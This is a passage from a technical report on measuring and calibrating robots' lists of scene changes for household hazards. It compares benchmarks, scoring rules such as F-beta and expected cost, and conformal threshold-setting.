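|---|---|---|
| Object found in a single image | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| Object found across the whole scene | 22.8 | 10.6 |
| Object found across the scene, with the right type of change | 18.5 | 7.7 |

The last row, which has the lowest scores, is the closest to a change report, because a change report lists each object once and gives the type of change. The kitchens are the harder set, which Wu and colleagues attribute to clutter and the moving viewpoint. The kitchens are also the part of the benchmark most like a household robot's work.

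The researchers compared their method with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that received both videos and listed the changes in words. They matched its answers to the labels by hand, so poor outlines did not lower its score. The test set has 150 varied pairs and 100 kitchen pairs, so the results can be converted into the measures that matter to a checker.

| | Varied scenes | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|
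| Real changes | 369 | 327 |
| Entries | 1,837 | 792 |
| Correct entries | 113 | 42 |
| Recall | 31% | 13% |
| Precision | 6% | 5% |
| Entries per pair of videos | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Real changes per pair | 2.5 | 3.3 |

In the kitchens, the model produced only about eight entries per report, and on average fewer than one was correct. The checker would read about 19 entries for each correct one, and seven out of eight changes would be missing from the reports.

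Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are not a reliable guide to how current models perform. The 2026 method by Xie and colleagues, which uses a vision-language model to check each suspected change, had a precision of 62%.

The baseline's average precision of 5.3 on the varied scenes also depends on a weak ranking of its entries. The model gave only rough confidence values, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which did not rank the entries reliably. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked them by a segmentation model's confidence in each object's outline. A clear outline is not evidence of a change, so this ranking is a poor guide to which entries were most likely to be real.

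Xu, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, *ARGOS*, on several collections of changed scenes and tested it on SceneDiff's videos. The pixels it marked as changed had a 62.5% overlap with those that had actually changed, against 30.3% for SceneDiff's own method. But ARGOS doesn't group the pixels into objects, so it needs a further step to produce a list of changes.

Pixel scores also favour large objects. If a sofa covering 50,000 pixels and a towel covering 1,000 both change, a detector that marks the sofa perfectly and misses the towel has an overlap of 98%. Small objects are difficult for ARGOS. In one cluttered scene, the model did not detect that a battery and a marker pen had been removed until the camera came closer.

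The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two detectors. When Wu and colleagues used only the depth difference, pixel overlap on the varied scenes rose from 39.1% to 41.2%, but scene-level average precision, which reflects the quality of the list of changes, fell from 22.8 to 12.5.

The method also failed completely on 11 of the 200 varied pairs, where the scene was large and full of similar items, such as identical products on market shelves. Removing one product exposed another like it, so the picture hardly changed. In two other pairs, the three-dimensional reconstruction failed. When Wu and colleagues tried a pair of videos with a person moving about, the method listed the person as a moved object until the researchers masked the person out by hand. The benchmark excludes such scenes, but a home robot will encounter them daily.

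### Revisiting a scene where nothing has changed

False entries are easiest to count in a scene that has not changed, because every reported change is false and no matching rule is needed. In the two unchanged warehouses of Xu and colleagues, FOCUS flagged 3.2% of the objects in the large warehouse and 10.3% in the small one. The system by Bogenberger and colleagues flagged 14.6% and 33.8%, respectively. DynamicGSG, a single-frame method, flagged 55.9% in the small warehouse and ran out of memory in the large one.

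These rates are per object, so they can't be compared with the 83% to 93% that Xie and colleagues measured for vision-language models, which is the share of unchanged video pairs with at least one false entry. If errors were independent, at FOCUS's lower rate of 3.2%, a report on a kitchen with 190 unchanged objects would contain at least one false entry 99.8% of the time.

The error rate also depends on the unit counted within a single test. In the small warehouse, the system by Bogenberger and colleagues wrongly flagged 33.8% of the objects but only 8.2% of the voxels. The share of objects is the relevant figure for a person checking the report, who reads it entry by entry.

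Xu and colleagues then revisited the warehouses after real changes. In one revisit, similar objects, such as a box of the same size with a different label, had replaced some of the originals. In another, some objects were missing.

| Revisit | Changed objects | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small warehouse, no change | 0 | | | 10.3% |
| Small warehouse, replaced objects | 27 | 100% | 73% | 9.2% |
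| Small warehouse, removed objects | 22 | 100% | 55% | 15.8% |
| Large warehouse, no change | 0 | | | 3.2% |
| Large warehouse, replaced objects | 82 | 68% | 39% | 5.4% |
| Large warehouse, removed objects | 94 | 83% | 38% | 7.9% |

DynamicGSG found 56% of the replaced objects and 64% of the removed ones in the small warehouse, with precision of 20% and 25% respectively. FOCUS had both higher recall and fewer false entries, so it separates changed objects from unchanged ones better than DynamicGSG does, rather than just operating at a different point on the same ROC curve.

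FOCUS had a lower false-positive rate in the large warehouse than in the small one, but its precision was also lower, mostly because the base rate (the share of objects that had changed) was smaller. The published rates imply about 136 objects in the small warehouse and about 1,700 in the large one. On the replacement revisit, about 20% of objects had changed in the small warehouse and about 5% in the large one. The kitchen example also has a base rate of 5%, so the large warehouse is the better guide to it. At a precision near 39%, about six in ten entries would be false.

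Removing objects led to more false entries for other objects. In the large warehouse, the false-positive rate rose from 3.2% when nothing had changed to 7.9% when 94 objects were missing. That is roughly 75 extra false entries, or about 0.8 per removed object. The researchers attribute the increase to the newly exposed sides of neighbouring objects and the way FOCUS updates its map as it goes.

A further experiment partly supports this explanation. Keeping the map fixed during the revisit reduced the share of unchanged voxels wrongly flagged from 10.4% to 7.6%. That was still more than twice the 3.2% measured when nothing had changed, so the map updates can't account for the whole increase.

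A test on an unchanged scene can underestimate the false entries that follow a real task, because a task such as clearing a table moves many objects at once and exposes whatever was behind them. But false entries next to a real change may be quicker to check than scattered ones, because the checker can look at the whole area at once. Grouping the report's entries by place would make this easier.

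FOCUS also ran on recordings from a real warehouse where people had removed boxes or fences. It detected 72% to 85% of the changed voxels and wrongly flagged 0.7% to 7.5% of the unchanged ones. These recordings have no labels for individual objects, so they can't be used to measure the precision of a list of changed objects.

### One system in several tests

Maggio and colleagues tested FOUND-IT++ on 110 pairs of scans from 3RScan, a public collection of rooms scanned more than once, and counted only newly appeared objects. Recall was 41% and precision 6%, so about 15 of every 16 reported objects were false. They attribute the low precision to large furniture that the system split into several objects. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the system received the correct camera positions and depths and the names of the objects in each scene.

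The same system appeared to perform far better when tested on a robot. In five rooms, the researchers had it map four named objects, swapped two of them, and sent the robot to put them back. Over ten runs, it noticed all 20 missing objects and found the new positions of 18. However, the robot was looking for only four objects, half of which had moved, and the success rates did not include false reports.

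The labels in 3RScan are incomplete. Oh and colleagues added labels for some missing changes to small objects, because the original outlines were sometimes too coarse. If the labels omit a keyboard's removal, a detector that correctly reports it is marked as having made a false entry. Some of the entries that Maggio and colleagues counted as false may therefore have been real changes, although they don't estimate how many.

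Oh and colleagues scored individual 3D points instead of objects. On their corrected 3RScan labels, OASIS-Map found 31% of the points that had appeared or disappeared, with a precision of 20%. For points on moved objects, recall was 24% and precision 70%. It did better in a car park where one car had often taken another's place, with 73% recall and 92% precision on the replaced cars.

LT-Mapper, which compares points without recognising objects, found 69% of the appeared or disappeared points in 3RScan at the same precision of 20%. This simpler method might be the better first stage for a robot that must not miss a new hazard. However, it can't recognise that an object has moved, and it found only 23% of the points on replaced cars.

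The robot system by Bogenberger and colleagues has been through more of these tests than any other, because three later teams used it for comparison.

| Test | What counts as a change | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogenberger and colleagues, two office areas | Added or removed object | 95% | Not reported |
| Maggio and colleagues, 3RScan | Appeared object | 23% | 6% |
| Xu and colleagues, small warehouse | Removed object | 23% | 14% |
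| Xu and colleagues, large warehouse | Removed object | 17% | 7% |
| Oh and colleagues, 3RScan | Appeared or disappeared point | 35% | 14% |
| Oh and colleagues, car park | Appeared or disappeared point | 14% | 38% |

The 95% is an average over additions and removals in two office areas, based on small counts. The recalls for additions, 90.9% and 87.5%, would match 10 out of 11 and 7 out of 8. The robot also chose where to look and had five or ten minutes to do so, whereas the other teams ran the system on fixed recordings. The warehouses were also difficult because their goods stood close together. In the large one, the system merged new detections into old objects 591 times.

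Researchers may also take more care in setting up their own system than a competitor's. Whatever the causes, a recall figure published for one place and one matching rule poorly predicts recall in another place or under another rule. A team that needs these figures to set a threshold will have to measure them in the kind of home or warehouse where its robot works.

### Few scenes, no hazard labels and no reader

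Most of these tests are small. FOCUS's object-level results come from two simulated warehouses, with one revisit for each kind of change. It found all 22 removed objects in the small warehouse, but a system with a true recall of 87% would find all 22 about one time in 20, even if the objects were independent. They are not, because objects in one scene share the same lighting and camera path, so adding objects to a scene improves the estimate less than adding scenes.

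None of these benchmarks labels which changes are dangerous, so none can measure hazard recall. SceneDiff records the name of each changed object, so someone could mark the hazards among its 1,009 objects. There would probably be few, because the people who filmed the varied scenes were told to use everyday items such as books, mugs and laptops. If ten were hazardous and the detector found seven, the 95% interval for hazard recall would run from about 35% to 93%. A useful test needs scenes with deliberately staged hazards, including flat towels, small batteries and other objects that detectors tend to miss.

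The tests also don't cover a robot reporting changes after its own task. A robot that has just cleared a kitchen has a record of which plates it picked up, and could use it to explain many of the changes it finds. FOCUS assumes that nothing changes while the robot is present. SceneDiff's cooking videos contain changes made during a task, but the detector has no record of what the cook did.

A benchmark counts a change as found once it is on the list, even if the person checking the list misses it. On the removal revisit to the large warehouse, FOCUS's detections would make a report of about 205 entries, of which 78 were correct and 127 were false. Its recall was 83%, so a checker relying on this report could find at most 83% of the removed objects. If the checker noticed 80% of the correct entries, they would act on 66% of the removed objects.

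## Scores that weight a missed hazard above a trivial entry

A team comparing two detectors, or two settings of one detector, usually wants a single score to choose by, but which option ranks higher can depend on the score. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, ran four standard classification methods on two public data sets and ranked the methods by each of ten scores. The ranking depended heavily on the score used.

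The same thing happens with the two kitchen settings. Setting A produces ten real changes and 19 false entries, while setting B produces seven real changes and six false entries. The table also includes an empty report, and the table's last row counts a missed hazard as 100 times as bad as reading one entry.

| Score | Setting A | Setting B | Empty report | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (lower is better) | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5% | B |
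| F1 (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0 | B |
| F2 (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0 | A |
| Expected cost in reviews (lower is better) | 29 | 43 | 100 | A |

The error rate is the share of all objects that the detector gets wrong, so a missed change counts the same as a false entry. Since 190 of the 200 objects didn't change, an empty report has a lower error rate than setting A. Hand and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates.

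### What F1 and F2 assume

F1 and F2 belong to a family of scores that combine precision and recall:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Fβ scores come from van Rijsbergen's work on document search in the 1970s. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) explains that β is meant to make recall β times as important as precision. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the score as an option for applications where recall matters more. β is by convention 0.5, 1 or 2, according to *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021).

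The effect of β is easier to see when the score is rewritten in terms of errors. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that

1 − F<sub>β</sub> = (β² × missed changes + false entries) / (β² × real changes + entries)

The numerator adds up the errors, counting each missed change as β² false entries. A miss therefore counts as one false entry in F1 and four in F2. A designer who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false entries would need a β of 10, far outside the usual range.

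Because of its denominator, F<sub>β</sub> can also be higher for the setting with the worse errors. With β = 2, the weighted errors total 19 for setting A and 4 × 3 + 6 = 18 for setting B. Setting A still has the better F2, because its 19 is divided by 69 and setting B's 18 by only 53. Setting A's divisor is larger because its list is longer. Ferrer points out that when two systems have the same weighted error total, F<sub>β</sub> is higher for the one that flags more items, whether or not it flags them correctly. That is an odd thing to reward in any field, and it is worse in a change report, where every extra entry takes time to read.

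These figures also count the plates as successes. Suppose instead that only the towel counts as a positive and setting B lists it in 70 of 100 kitchens. F2 over those 100 kitchens is then 0.15 for setting A and 0.21 for setting B, so the ranking reverses again. Setting A scores higher only if β is above about 5.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that the F-measure rests on flawed assumptions and is unsuitable in most contexts. A long-standing complaint is that it ignores true negatives. Hand and colleagues answer that this suits some purposes and not others. It suits a change report, since nobody benefits from hearing that 171 objects stayed where they were. The F-measure's light penalty for a miss and its reward for a long list are better reasons to avoid it.

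### Expected cost

Expected cost uses the same sum that gave the break-even of 53 reviews between the two settings:

expected cost per report = entries × cost of a review + missed hazards × cost of a miss

If a miss counts as much as 100 reviews, setting A scores 29 and setting B scores 13 + 0.3 × 100 = 43, where lower is better. The figure of 100 is a value judgement that anyone can see and dispute. Hand and colleagues describe a score for card fraud detection, T1, that has the same form. It adds up the cost of investigating every flagged transaction, including the real frauds, and a larger cost for each missed fraud. *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* describes a 2022 contest in which the organisers ranked some entries by the mean cost of diagnosis and treatment per patient.

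If the checker notices 85% of hazards on the long list and 95% on the short one, as in the earlier example, the penalty scores become 44 for setting A and 46.5 for setting B.

Researchers in speaker recognition, who build systems to decide whether a recording is of a particular person, use a version called the detection cost function:

detection cost = C<sub>miss</sub> × P(miss) × P(target) + C<sub>false</sub> × P(false alarm) × P(not target)

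C<sub>miss</sub> and C<sub>false</sub> are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. For a change report, the target is a hazardous change and a false alarm is any needless entry. Ferrer reports that speech researchers widely use expected cost, including in the regular evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute, but that it is standard in few other fields.

The function takes the base rate, P(target), as a separate input. A team can stage a hazard in every test kitchen to measure the miss rate, then calculate the score with the much lower base rate of a real home. Precision measured in the staged kitchens would be far higher than in real homes.

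Ferrer recommends dividing a system's cost by that of the best system that ignores its input. For a change report, that system lists either nothing or everything, whichever has the lower cost. A ratio above 1 means the detector is worse than no detector. In the kitchen with one hazard, an empty report has a cost of 100, so setting A, with 28 needless entries, scores 0.28, and setting B scores 0.42.

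This check matters most when hazards are rare. If only one task in 50 leaves a hazard and a miss counts as much as 100 reviews, an empty report has an average penalty of 2, compared with about 29 for setting A and 14 for setting B. On those assumptions, the robot should not send a report. If a miss counts as much as 4,000 reviews, the earlier estimate for a towel on a hob, the penalty is 80 for the empty report, 29 for setting A and 37 for setting B. Both settings are then better than an empty report, and setting A is the better of the two.

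### Net benefit

Some medical researchers turn the cost into a benefit. They choose a probability *p* at which acting on a warning is only just worthwhile, then calculate

net benefit = true positives / N − [p / (1 − p)] × false positives / N

In medicine, N is the number of patients. For change reports, it can be the number of reports, with listed hazards as true positives and needless entries as false positives. Choosing *p* is a value judgement. If finding a hazard justifies reading 100 needless entries, *p* is about 1% and each needless entry subtracts 1/100. Setting A then has a net benefit of 1 − 28/100 = 0.72, the same as listing 72% of hazards and nothing else. Setting B has a net benefit of 0.7 − 12.3/100 = 0.58.

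A decision curve plots net benefit against *p*. In the kitchen, setting A is best when *p* is below about 1.9%, and setting B is best from there to about 5.4%. Above that, even setting B's list isn't worth reading. A manufacturer could use such a curve to choose default settings for customers with different tolerance for long lists, without having to agree on how much harm to assign to a fire.

Ferrer shows that net benefit equals the base rate minus an expected cost, so the two metrics rank detectors in the same order if they use the same costs. She prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 always marks the point where a detector becomes useless.

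### Giving worse hazards more weight

Hazard recall treats all hazards alike. Severity-weighted recall gives each one a weight for how much harm it could do:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of reported hazards / total weight of all hazards

Suppose a robot leaves a towel on the hob, with a severity weight of 100, and a knife near the edge of the counter, with a severity weight of 10. A report that lists only the knife has a hazard recall of 50% but a severity-weighted recall of 10/110, or 9%. Under these weights, finding one such towel counts as much as finding ten such knives.

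The 2022 heart-murmur contest used weights in a similar way. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, which describes an entry, explains that the weighted accuracy counted recordings with a murmur five times, those the expert had marked "unknown" three times, and those without a murmur once. A weight for "unknown" would also be useful for robots. A scorer could give partial credit to a report that the hob was out of view, since that warns the checker to look.

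Severity-weighted recall does not penalize false or trivial entries, so a report listing all 200 objects would score 100%. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of entries in the report.

### Counting needless entries per report

Radiologists have a similar problem when they search a scan for tumours. They can mark any number of suspicious places, but nobody can count the tumour-free places they correctly left unmarked. Without that count, they can't calculate a false-positive rate or draw an ordinary ROC curve. The free-response ROC curve instead plots the share of tumours marked against the average number of false marks per scan as the threshold falls.

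For a change report, the vertical axis would be hazard recall and the horizontal axis the number of needless entries per report. Setting A is the point at 28 needless entries and 100% recall, and setting B is the point at 12.3 and 70%. A robot can count its unchanged objects, but a map that split them more finely would lower the false-positive rate without reducing the number of needless entries. However, the curve treats false and trivial entries as equally burdensome.

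The horizontal axis has no natural end, so the area under the curve depends on where the researcher cuts it off. It is simpler to compare how many alarms detectors raise at the same recall. *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* does this for hospital systems that predict cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Its deep learning system raised 53% as many alarms per 1,000 beds as one established warning score and 31% as many as another.

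### The PhysioNet 2015 scoring rule

Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, describe a contest to reduce false alarms in intensive care. The organisers collected 1,250 recordings in which a bedside monitor had sounded an alarm for one of five life-threatening heart rhythms. Entrants received 750 to develop their programs, and the organisers kept 500 for the test. Each program had to decide whether an alarm was true or should be suppressed. The score was

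score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

A false negative (FN), a true alarm that the program suppressed, counts five times as much as a false positive (FP), a false alarm that it let through.

The contest attracted 38 teams. The best program that used only data from before the alarm scored 81.39. It kept 92% of the true alarms and suppressed 88% of the false ones. The runner-up scored 79.44, keeping 94% and suppressing 82%. These figures imply that the winner suppressed 12 of the 157 true alarms and let through 42 of the 343 false ones, compared with 10 and 61 for the runner-up. If the penalty for suppressing a true alarm had been 14 instead of 5, the runner-up would have finished ahead.

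A penalty of five is lenient for events that can kill. On the test recordings, a program that suppressed every alarm, including all 157 true ones, would have scored 30.4, only one point below the 31.4 for a program that kept every alarm.

The rule would work even worse for a change report, because it gives credit for true negatives. If only the towel counts as a positive, a kitchen report that lists nothing scores 97.5 and setting A scores 86. True negatives made up a much smaller share of the cases in the contest, because a bedside monitor had already selected the alarms.

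The results are also of little use for assessing trivial entries, because experts labelled each alarm as true or false without judging whether it called for any action. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022), a review of 69 publications, found the same limitation in most attempts to reduce the number of alarms. The reviewers found no system that classified alarms by whether they needed a response, and they attribute this to a lack of data. A later PhysioNet contest, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, also scored the timing of warnings.

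### Arbitrary weights, disputed labels and rare hazards

Nobody can derive from first principles that a missed hazard is worth 100 reviews rather than 60 or 300. But a score without an explicit weight still has an implicit one. F1 uses a weight of 1, which is much harder to defend for a fire. The exact weight often doesn't matter. Setting A has the lower expected loss at 60, 100 and 300, because all three are above the break-even of 53. A team should publish the break-even with the score and choose its weight before seeing the results. Hand and colleagues repeat a warning that researchers could otherwise "engineer" better performance by picking a convenient measure.

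Disagreement about severity is harder to deal with. PhysioNet kept only alarms that at least two experts had reviewed and on which a two-thirds majority agreed. That gives cleaner labels but removes the doubtful cases, which may be the hardest for a program. For a change report, it would be better to keep disputed hazards and calculate a separate score with each person's weights. If a second person gives the towel a weight of 50 and the knife 30, a report listing only the knife rises from 9% to 38%, but one listing only the towel still scores higher, at 62%. The ranking would reverse for someone who considered the knife worse, perhaps because a toddler lives in the house. Averaging the weights would hide that difference, so there is good reason to let the household change them.

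All of these scores are noisy when hazards are rare. The PhysioNet test set had only six true alarms for ventricular fibrillation or flutter, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Even a program that kept all six would have a 95% confidence interval for recall of 54% to 100%. Severity weights add to the noise because a single heavily weighted item, such as a towel, can account for most of the total.

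Staged hazards reduce the noise only if there are enough of them. Suppose setting A lists everything that setting B does, plus 16 more entries per report. A team stages one hazard in each of ten kitchens, and setting A finds three that setting B misses. The 95% interval for that share is 7% to 65%. If a missed hazard counts as much as 100 reviews, the extra entries save the equivalent of 7 to 65 reviews per report, so the team can't tell whether they justify 16 more reviews. If the team stages 100 hazards and setting A finds 30 that setting B misses, the interval is 21% to 40%. The extra entries are then clearly worthwhile, because even the low end saves more than 16 reviews.

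### Hazard recall at fixed list lengths

Even a well-chosen score can hide an important difference. In a second PhysioNet event, programs could also use the 30 seconds of data after the alarm. The top two scored 85.04 and 84.96, but one suppressed 1% of the true alarms and 80% of the false ones, while the other suppressed 5% and 88%. A hospital would want to know this before buying either program. Clifford's *False alarm reduction in critical care* also gives the best later scores for each type of alarm, which ranged from 76.7 for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, to 100 for extreme tachycardia. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to performance on any one type.

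A team can avoid this problem by publishing its change report's hazard recall at several list lengths. Card companies face a similar limit because they can investigate only so many cases, and in 2008 Hand and others proposed scoring fraud detectors by how much fraud remains once that limit is reached. The table uses invented figures to show how the results might look for a robot tested on 100 kitchens with one staged hazard in each.

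| Entries on the list | Hazards listed | 95% interval | Extra entries per extra hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 38–58% | |
| 10 | 66% | 56–75% | 28 |
| 20 | 85% | 76–91% | 53 |
| 30 | 92% | 85–96% | 143 |

Readers can use the last column to apply their own weights. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 100 reviews would stop at 20 entries, while someone who considers it as bad as 500 would accept 30. In homes where only one task in 50 leaves a hazard, every figure in that column would be 50 times as high.

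Hand and colleagues warn that when detectors are compared on several measures, one may do better on some and worse on others, leaving no overall winner. For example, one detector may find more hazards than another in the first five entries but fewer in the first 30. The team should therefore decide in advance how many entries its checkers will read, choose the detector that scores best on the row for that length, and publish the other rows for users who will read more or fewer.

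## Setting the threshold from recorded data

A change score means little until someone has tested it on recordings. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) reports tests of two public detectors on photographs with and without fire or smoke. At a threshold of 0.5, the first detector missed 17.3% of the images showing fire or smoke and the second missed 8.4%. To keep misses down to 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

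A robot can record an unchanged scene by itself, and those recordings show how many false entries each threshold produces. Measuring how many hazards each threshold misses requires recordings of hazards, and someone has to stage and label each hazard.

### Replaying a scene in which nothing changed

Xu and colleagues calibrate FOCUS without any labels. They reuse the recording from which the robot built its map, since nothing can have changed between the map and its own source. The procedure has four steps:

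1. Freeze the map and play the recording back as if the robot had returned later. Any sign of change must come from sensor noise or from errors in the map.
2. Split the frames into two interleaved halves, and use one half to estimate how much each object's appearance and depth normally vary.
3. Run the other half through the detector and note each object's highest log-odds of change.
4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these values, chosen to match the acceptable false-positive rate.

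The kitchen's budget of six false entries allows a rate of 3.2%. All 200 objects in the replay are unchanged, so about six of them may score above the threshold. The threshold is therefore the seventh-highest score.

The method uses the highest value because FOCUS reports an object as soon as its log-odds cross the threshold and never withdraws the report. If an unchanged object had a 1% chance of crossing in each frame, and the frames were independent, about 40% of unchanged objects in view for 50 frames would be reported. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a similar calibration for warnings that a robot is about to fail, which uses the highest score in each successful run.

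A few bad frames can distort the highest score, so FOCUS limits how much any one frame can count towards a change. Without this limit, a few unchanged objects reached extreme scores during the replay and raised the threshold for every object.

Real sensors also raise the threshold. The robot's position estimate drifts and its depth readings are noisy, so unchanged objects differ more from the map and score higher. The quantile rises with their scores, and changed objects with weak evidence no longer reach it. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason for FOCUS's lower recall in a real warehouse, where it found 75% of the voxels of removed objects, compared with 76% in the simulated warehouses. The loss could be larger for a flat towel, which already scores low.

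A replay also understates the noise of a later visit, because it has the same light and camera path as the map. On the unchanged revisits, FOCUS's false-positive rate was about three times as high in the small warehouse as in the large one, so if both had the same target rate, at least one differed from it. Chance adds error too. With the threshold at the seventh-highest of 200 independent scores, the 95% range for the true rate is about 1.4% to 6.3%, or 3 to 12 false entries in the kitchen. Recording the unchanged kitchen again at different times of day and along different paths would give a more realistic threshold.

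### A threshold with no error target

SceneDiff doesn't need a calibration recording. Wu and colleagues derive its threshold from the scores themselves by maximum-entropy thresholding, which researchers published in 1985 as a way to divide a grey picture into dark and light areas. The method sorts the scores into bins and tries a cut between each pair of neighbouring bins. For the group on each side of the cut it calculates

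entropy = −Σ q log q

where *q* is the share of the group's scores in each bin. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The method chooses the cut with the highest total for the two groups.

Suppose nothing has changed in a room, and the four bins, from the lowest scores to the highest, hold 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the regions.

| Cut | Entropy below | Entropy above | Total |
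|---|---|---|---|
| After the first bin | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the second bin | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| After the third bin | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The second cut has the highest total, so the method marks 20% of the regions as changed although none of them changed. The calculation does not account for false entries or missed changes.

Wu and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the best fixed threshold on their validation videos, although a hand-tuned threshold gave better pixel overlap. It also adapts to each scene, since bad light that raises every score also raises the threshold. It is a reasonable default for someone with no calibration data, but a team that has promised its checkers at most six false entries needs a different method.

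### Counting false alarms as people experience them

In their study of microphones that detect hidden vehicles, Xu and Sankar limited the share of hazard-free sound windows that could trigger a warning, then measured false alarms per hour. They divided their recordings into five groups, set the threshold on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the groups.

The system updates every tenth of a second, so a 2% window limit allows 720 warnings an hour. But consecutive warnings count as one alarm, so the hourly alarm rate can't be calculated from the limit alone. Change reports have the same problem because the software merges detections from many frames into one entry. The team should therefore run the whole system on unchanged scenes and count the entries in the finished reports.

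With only about 0.1 hours of hazard-free sound, each false alarm adds 9.7 to the hourly rate. The rates of 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour at the three limits therefore represent about 6, 11 and 27 alarms. The small sample also weakens the comparison with an older decision rule, which detected the same 88% of vehicles with 185 false alarms per hour instead of 107, a difference of about eight alarms.

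To estimate a false-alarm rate to within about 20%, a team needs to record roughly 100 false alarms. That takes about an hour at 107 false alarms per hour, but about 100 hours at one per hour. For a change report, as in the benchmark tests, separate visits add more information than extra objects filmed on the same visit.

### Limiting the share of missed hazards

To limit missed hazards, a team can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on the rank order of past scores and doesn't assume they follow a bell curve.

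Suppose a team stages *n* hazardous changes, runs the detector and sorts their scores. The method assumes that the next hazard is exchangeable with these, which means that its score is equally likely to fall in any position in the order. There are *n* + 1 positions. If the team puts the threshold at the lowest of the *n* scores and lists everything at or above it, the report omits the next hazard only if that hazard scores below all the others. The probability is

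P(miss) = 1 / (n + 1)

For this to be at most 1%, *n* + 1 must be at least 100, so the team needs at least 99 hazards, even if the threshold includes all of them. With 98, the team can guarantee 1% only by listing every object. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives a more general form of this minimum.

With more recorded hazards, the threshold can be higher. If it is set at the *k*-th lowest score, the probability of a miss is at most *k*/(*n* + 1). A team with 199 hazards can use the second-lowest score and still meet the 1% limit, so one hazard with an unusually low score no longer determines the length of every report.

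The 1% miss rate is an average over the sets of 99 hazards that the team might have staged. A particular set may contain no difficult hazards, which makes the threshold too high. The true miss rate exceeds 1% if none of the *n* staged hazards comes from the lowest-scoring 1% of all hazards, which has probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>. This probability is 37% for 99 hazards, and the team needs 299 hazards to reduce it to 5%.

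| Limit on missed hazards | Hazards needed for an average guarantee | Hazards needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, argue that confidence requires many more hazards than this. The general formula they use gives about 15,000 hazards for a 1% limit with 95% confidence, but it is very loose when misses are rare. The direct calculation shows that confidence requires about three times as many hazards, not 150 times. A manufacturer that installs one threshold in thousands of robots should record the extra hazards, because an unlucky calibration would affect all of them.

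The same argument can limit false alarms if the scores come from normal runs, but the threshold needs a correction when there are few runs. With 20 normal runs, the usual 95% quantile is the 19th-lowest score, and a new normal run will exceed it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal correction uses the 20th-lowest score instead, which lowers this probability to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a system that detects robot failures, uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

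### Measured misses and false alarms

Luo and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a driver warning system and to a robot that should warn when a grasp is about to fail. The driving tests had only about 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. The table compares their results with Sandireddy's.

| System | Target for misses | Measured misses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver warning | 5% | Within the guaranteed limit | Below 1% |
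| Robot grasping | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Robot grasping | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Fire and smoke | 5% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.2–3.0% |
| Fire and smoke | 1% | 0.9–1.0% | 6.7–21.9% |

All the systems kept misses close to or below the target, but the number of false alarms varied widely. If a kitchen robot had the same false-alarm rates as the fire detectors, it would report 2 to 6 of the 199 harmless objects with a 5% miss target, and 13 to 44 with a 1% target. The test conditions were favourable because Sandireddy calibrated and tested on random halves of the same image collection.

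The guarantee holds no matter how bad the detector is. When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasping score with random numbers, misses stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of successful grasps. They also proved that, with too few examples, any warning system based only on rank order must produce many false alarms. With 49 hazards and a 1% limit, such a system would have to list at least half of all harmless objects.

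*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples. A person watched 200 simulated drone flights and stopped the 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. The researchers repeatedly calibrated a warning system on 30 of these and tested it on the rest. Its average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. However, 30 examples can't support a limit below 1/31, or 3.2%.

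Far lower miss rates are possible with more examples. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that predicts the region a person near a robot will move into, and the person left that region in only 0.016% of cases. Guaranteeing a rate that low would take about 6,250 examples. Recordings of ordinary human movement can supply that many, but nobody has enough recordings of hazards such as a towel left on a hob.

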